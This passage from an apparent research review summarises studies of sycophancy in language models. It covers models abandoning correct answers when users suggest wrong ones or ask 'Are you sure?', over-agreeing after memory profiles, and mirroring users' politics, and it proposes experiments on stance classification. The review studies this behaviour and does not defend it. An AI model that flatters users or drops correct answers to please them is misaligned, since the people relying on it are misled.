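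Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models from five families. These ranged from base models, which have had no training as assistants, to the released versions. They placed a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question. To measure its influence separately from the model's confidence, they computed the *gap*, the lead of the model's own answer $\hat a$ over the suggested answer $x$:

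$$\text{gap} = \log p(\hat a)-\log p(x)$$

The *push* is how much the claim shrinks the gap in natural log probability between the model's own answer and the suggested one. The model adopts the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. If the model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested one 10%, the gap is 2.1, and a push of 2.5 changes the answer. If the probabilities are 98% and 1%, the gap is 4.6, and the same push narrows it without changing the answer.

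The claim pushed every base model toward the suggested answer. Sources had much the same order of influence on base models as on the versions trained from them, with a professor's claim having more effect than an unreliable stranger's. Even the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses no answer, had between half and all of the effect of a professor's claim. Part of the effect may therefore be contextual entrainment.

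When the user replied to an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers, while every version with further training gave up correct answers more often than its base model. Nguyen and Kim's passage appears in the same message as the question, before the model has answered, so it is more like the claims that base models already respond to than like these later objections.

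### The same claim from users, experts and tools

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that the usual explanation of sycophancy puts too much emphasis on the user. They use the term *in-context updating* for when a model revises its answer based on information in the prompt. This is often useful, for example when the prompt corrects an outdated fact. In their view, *factual sycophancy* occurs when the same process gives too much weight to a user's unsupported false claim.

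They tested two models from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). From MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, they selected those that a model answered correctly, then added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. To make the error tempting, they used the wrong option that another model, Llama-3.3-70B, rated most plausible. The claim stayed the same while its source varied:

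- the user, as in "I believe the answer is B"
- a friend or another person with no stated expertise
- a professor, researcher or other expert
- a textbook, encyclopedia or other reference work
- several independent sources that agreed
- a lookup tool that the model called

Experts, reference works and tools changed the models' answers far more often than users did. Users had more influence than people with no stated expertise, so the user being the source of a claim still mattered somewhat. When Shapira and colleagues told models that a source had been correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, models followed more accurate sources more often. For most models, a tool's result had nearly as much influence when the user reported it as when it came directly from the tool.

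In another test, the user and an outside source endorsed different wrong answers in the same prompt. Models that changed their answer sided more often with the source that seemed more trustworthy, in many cases by a large margin. If sycophancy were the main cause, they would have sided more often with the user.

### Hiding the answer from the user

The user is also the audience for the answer, so Shapira and colleagues varied who would see it. The prompt said either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false claim shifted answers by a similar amount in both conditions.

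To check whether the models had ignored these instructions, Shapira and colleagues asked them who would receive the answer. They also gave the models a separate choice in which the option that earned the most points depended on whether the user would see the response.

The result is evidence against the idea that a model agrees only while the user is watching. But approval training could still have caused the behavior, because a habit rewarded in training could continue when the user is not watching. Both prompts also stated that only factual correctness would count toward the score, which may have reduced any tendency to please the user.

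Whom a model is addressing may matter more when the task has no established correct answer. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) used people's descriptions of their own conflicts. It compared seven models' independent judgments of whether those people were in the wrong with what the models told users. The responses to users were more agreeable or less committal. Stance classification has a correct label but often requires interpretation, so neither result can be assumed to apply to it.

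### Less sycophantic models also learned less

Shapira and colleagues then added questions that the models had answered incorrectly, with the user or a credible source endorsing the correct option. These made up half of the set. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 seemed less sycophantic largely because it changed its answer less often, whoever made the suggestion.

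This comparison between models could reflect confidence, since a larger gap protects an answer from any claim. Interventions on a single model provide better evidence. Shapira and colleagues tried two system prompts that warned against agreeing with the user. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they also tried *activation steering*, which adds a chosen direction to the model's internal activations. These interventions reduced adoption of both the user's claims and claims from credible sources. The two reductions correlated at 0.87 for the four frontier models and 0.90 for the two open ones.

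The system prompts mentioned only the user, but they also made models less responsive to other sources. The gentler prompt cut the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B gave in to users from 57.4% to 21.8%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 57.0% to 35.9%.

### Removing 1,000 weights

Two behaviors can rise and fall together without using the same parts of a model. To look for shared parts, Shapira and colleagues set some of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to zero, which they call *pruning*. They chose weights in three steps:

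1. They collected 512 examples per model in which it abandoned a correct answer because the user suggested a wrong one or expressed doubt.
2. For each weight $w$, they estimated how much less likely the sycophantic responses would become without it. With $\ell$ for the *loss*, which is higher when a response is less likely, the estimate is $-w\,\partial\ell/\partial w$.
3. They excluded the weights that seemed most important for ordinary questions and instructions, then zeroed the 1,000 highest-scoring weights that were left, about one in ten million.

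None of the examples contained a claim from an outside source. The table shows results before and after pruning. The first three rows give the percentage of answers that changed under pressure from the user. The next three give the increase in the log-odds of the claimed answer, a measure similar to Yao and colleagues' push. The feedback score measures how often a model's comments on a text were too positive.

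| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| User suggests a wrong answer or expresses doubt | 57.4 → 37.5 | 51.3 → 29.4 |
| User objects after the answer | 84.7 → 48.6 | 38.1 → 14.8 |
| User gives a reason for a wrong answer | 89.7 → 55.4 | 72.1 → 45.5 |
| False claim from the user | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| False claim from a reliable source | 6.49 → 3.88 | 24.97 → 15.91 |
| Correct claim from a reliable source | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |
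| Accuracy on MMLU | 57.0 → 57.7 | 67.9 → 64.3 |
| Feedback score | 49.4 → 49.9 | 42.2 → 47.9 |

Pruning reduced the influence of reliable sources as well as that of users. In Llama, the effect of a reliable source's correct claim fell by 53%, compared with 40% for a false one. In Qwen, the effect fell by 25% for a correct claim and 36% for a false one. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same parts of the models had almost no effect on sycophancy.

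Shapira and colleagues also repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. Of the resulting weights, 38.8% in Llama and 30.2% in Qwen were among the 1,000 chosen for sycophancy. Repeating the sycophancy selection with new examples recovered 84.7% of those 1,000 weights in Llama and 69.9% in Qwen, while a selection based on recalling facts shared about 1%. The two behaviors therefore share some weights, but far from all.

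The feedback row is the most relevant to stance classification. Pruning did not make the models less sycophantic when commenting on a text, and Qwen's score rose. It also had little consistent effect on excessive validation of users' personal decisions. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy may not be a single failure.

### How a user's opinion reaches the answer

*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traces a user's opinion through Llama-3.1-8B. The study uses science questions that the model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user endorsed a wrong option. In one, the correct answer is "(D) Helium", but the model switches to "(B) Hydrogen" when the user favors B.

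Researchers used activation patching, as Huang and colleagues did with reworded policy statements. They replaced the residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time, with the one from the prompt without an opinion. Patching a late layer restores the answer in any case, so they needed a way to distinguish the opinion's effect from the process of choosing an answer.

The control was a third prompt, which contained no opinion but swapped the labels of helium and hydrogen. The model again changed its answer from D to B, this time correctly. With the control prompt, patching had almost no effect before layer 17, so the model apparently retrieves its answer from that layer on. With the opinion prompt, patching began to restore the original answer around layer 12. The opinion thus reached the last token several layers before the model retrieved an answer.

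Chen and colleagues found a small set of attention heads in the earlier layers that carried the opinion. When they replaced the outputs of four of these heads with the outputs from the prompt without an opinion, sycophantic answers fell from 100% to 13.5%. The rate started at 100% because they selected questions that the model had answered sycophantically. Removing any one of the top heads raised accuracy by up to 44 points when the prompt contained a wrong opinion and lowered it by at most 6 points when the prompt contained no opinion. In the Mistral and Gemma models they also tested, the opinion was spread over more heads.

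These *opinion heads* do more than copy words. When the user in one test described hydrogen as the lightest and most abundant element instead of naming it or giving its letter, eight of the ten most important heads were the same as before. None of the ten met the usual criteria for *induction heads*, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed it earlier.

The heads seem to indicate which option the user favors, which later layers then turn into an answer. When Chen and colleagues transplanted the output of one of these heads into an unrelated question, it did little to promote the original wrong answer. The effect was about a fifth as large as it was for heads in the later layers.

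Asking "Are you sure?" worked differently from stating an opinion. The user expressed doubt without proposing an answer, and only four of the ten most important attention heads were the same as for a stated opinion. Some of the others carried the model's original correct answer and seemed to suppress it. An encyclopedia entry doesn't dispute an answer the model has given, so if either mechanism is involved, it is more likely to be the one for stated opinions.

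Seven of the ten opinion heads were also among the top ten in the base version of Llama, but the ten had less than half the effect there (0.051 compared with 0.116 on Chen and colleagues' scale). This agrees with Yao and colleagues' finding that base models already defer to claims in a prompt. Later training seems to strengthen this mechanism rather than create it.

### Context without an explicit opinion

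The experiments described so far used a single sentence that stated or questioned an answer. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) studied longer context that need not contain any opinion about the question. They recorded 38 students' conversations with a chatbot over two weeks, averaging about 34,000 tokens per student, and placed these conversations before new requests. In other tests, they used a *memory profile*, a summary of what the conversations revealed about the user, or unrelated conversations generated by ChatGPT.

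One study distinguishes two kinds of sycophancy. *Agreement sycophancy* is excessive approval of the user. The researchers measured it by asking models for advice on ten personal conflicts in which readers of an online forum had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, then counting the responses that suggested no wrongdoing. *Perspective sycophancy* is excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint. To measure it, the researchers had students rate how closely explanations of political topics matched the students' own views.

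The table gives the change in agreement sycophancy, in percentage points, relative to a prompt without context. A dash means no significant change or no figure in the text.

| Model | Unrelated conversations | User's conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +15 | +25 | – |
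| GPT-5.1 | – | – | – |

Unrelated conversations, which contained no information about the user, still made three models more agreeable. Memory profiles had the largest effects in three models, but they came with an instruction to personalize the response, which may have contributed. Llama 4 Scout's figures are less reliable because Jain and colleagues excluded 55% of its unrelated contexts and 38% of its user conversations, which had made it produce nonsense.

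Perspective sycophancy, the extent to which a model's explanation matches the user's politics, did not rise significantly with context alone. It rose when the model could infer those politics from the conversations. The match was rated from 1 to 4, and how well the model inferred the user's politics was rated on a five-point scale. For each additional point on the second scale, the match rating rose by 0.20 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 for GPT-4.1 mini.

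Slanted passages are closer to perspective sycophancy, because the direction of the shift depends on an attitude the model infers from the context. But a political explanation can reasonably take the reader into account, whereas a tweet's stance does not depend on who asks about it. The rise in agreement after unrelated conversations is more like distraction, which would not explain why hostile and favorable passages lead to different labels.

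### Why trust in the passage is not enough

Shapira and colleagues' explanation works well for factual questions because a claim about the answer is evidence. Suppose a model gives option A a 70% probability and options B, C and D 10% each. A source that is right 90% of the time, and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, chooses B. The source is 27 times as likely to choose B if B is correct as if A is, since $0.9/(0.1/3)=27$. The probability of B should rise to 75%, so a sensible reader would switch to B. A model that treats an unsupported opinion as if it came from such a source is right to update, but updates too much.

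The attitude of an encyclopedia entry is not evidence of which side a tweet takes. If a model gives "favor" a 70% probability before reading the entry, the entry's attitude shouldn't change that, however reliable the encyclopedia is. Even a reader who believed every word of a hostile entry on face masks could see that a tweet praises masks. Too much trust in evidence therefore can't by itself explain why a model misclassifies the tweet after reading the entry.

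The model must also make an error of relevance. It might answer a different question, such as whether masks are good, or attribute the entry's attitude to the tweet's author. In-context updating could then produce the misclassification, with a more credible passage causing a larger error.

### One cause or two

The best argument for a shared cause is that models also defer to sources other than the user. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, credible sources moved models more than users did, and some of the same weights contributed to both kinds of influence. An encyclopedia entry looks like a credible source. Chen and colleagues' opinion heads also respond when the user describes an answer without naming it, and a hostile entry could perhaps suggest "against" in a similar way without containing the word.

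But every source in these experiments made a claim about the answer to the question the model was asked. Nobody tested a text that discussed the topic without answering the question, such as an encyclopedia entry on masks supplied with a tweet about masks. In a stance prompt, the equivalent of Shapira and colleagues' claims would be an expert's statement that the tweet opposes masks, which would be relevant evidence.

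The feedback results are also evidence against a single cause. Feedback sycophancy and passage adoption both involve judging one text when the prompt also contains another attitude, and pruning did not reduce feedback sycophancy. The comparison is imperfect because feedback is a free-form response to a user's feelings about the text, while a stance label is a single word.

The effect and sycophancy seem more likely to share part of their mechanism than to have a single cause or two unrelated ones. The shared part may carry attitudes and claims from the context into the answer, while a separate failure may let in an attitude that is irrelevant to the question. No experiment has tested this on stance classification.

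### Giving one passage two sources

One deciding experiment would take a single passage about the target and attribute it to the user in some prompts and to an encyclopedia in others. Its text and position would stay the same. The researcher would need hostile and favorable versions, written in a style that either source could plausibly use. For each source, the effect of the passage's attitude is

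$$E=\log\frac{P(\text{against}\mid\text{hostile})}{P(\text{favor}\mid\text{hostile})}-\log\frac{P(\text{against}\mid\text{favorable})}{P(\text{favor}\mid\text{favorable})}$$

Suppose a model assigns 60% to "against" and 30% to "favor" with the hostile version, and 40% and 50% with the favorable one. Then $E = 0.69+0.22=0.91$. Any influence that is equal for both versions, such as extra length, cancels out. Like Yao and colleagues' push, $E$ registers shifts too small to change a label.

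| Result | Explanation it favors |
|---|---|
| Larger effect when the user is the source | Agreement with the user |
| Larger effect when the encyclopedia is the source | Updating according to credibility |
| Same effect for both | A process that ignores the source, such as copying words or mixing the tones of the two texts |

Equal effects could also mean that the model's tendencies to agree with the user and to rely on the encyclopedia happen to be equally strong. To check, the researcher could also attribute the passage to a stranger and to an encyclopedia with a reputation for errors. Another prompt should contain a claim about the tweet itself, such as an expert's view that it opposes masks. If that claim affects the model's classification no more than a passage with the same attitude toward masks does, the model is failing to distinguish relevant from irrelevant information.

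Experiments that vary whose view the passage is said to express should use several wordings for each attribution. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about everyday choices, such as what to name a cat. Compared with the neutral question "Is Luna the better choice?", saying "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" raised agreement by 24 points on average. Asking "Luna is the better choice, right?" lowered it by 7, although both wordings reveal the same preference. A researcher who used only one wording to present the passage as the user's view could therefore find either strong agreement or resistance.

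### Removing the opinion heads

The other experiment would remove Chen and colleagues' opinion heads from Llama-3.1-8B while it classifies tweets. Nguyen and Kim found that the hostile rewrites lowered this model's accuracy by 10 points on average, so there is a sizable effect to remove. They used a version compressed to 4-bit weights, so the researcher should first reproduce their result without the compression.

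The researcher would measure $E$ for slanted passages with and without the heads. As a check, some prompts should include the user's opinion about the tweet's label, such as "I think this tweet opposes masks". Removing the heads should weaken the influence of that opinion. If it also weakens the passage's influence by a similar proportion, both effects depend on these heads. If only the user's opinion loses influence, the passage affects the answer through other parts of the model. If neither changes, the heads found with science questions may not serve the same function in stance classification, and the experiment would be inconclusive.

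Accuracy without a passage is again an essential control. A model has to get a tweet's stance from the prompt, unlike the answer to a science question, so the opinion heads might carry the tweet's own attitude through to the answer. In that case, a smaller passage effect would not show that the distortion had been fixed.

If the passage affects the answer through another route, patching individual attention heads between prompts with favorable and hostile passages could find it. The label-swapped control is easy to adapt, with "A" meaning "favor" and "B" meaning "against" in one prompt and the reverse in the other. Heads that matter only when the passage changes would carry information about its attitude, while heads that also matter when the letters change would help determine the answer.
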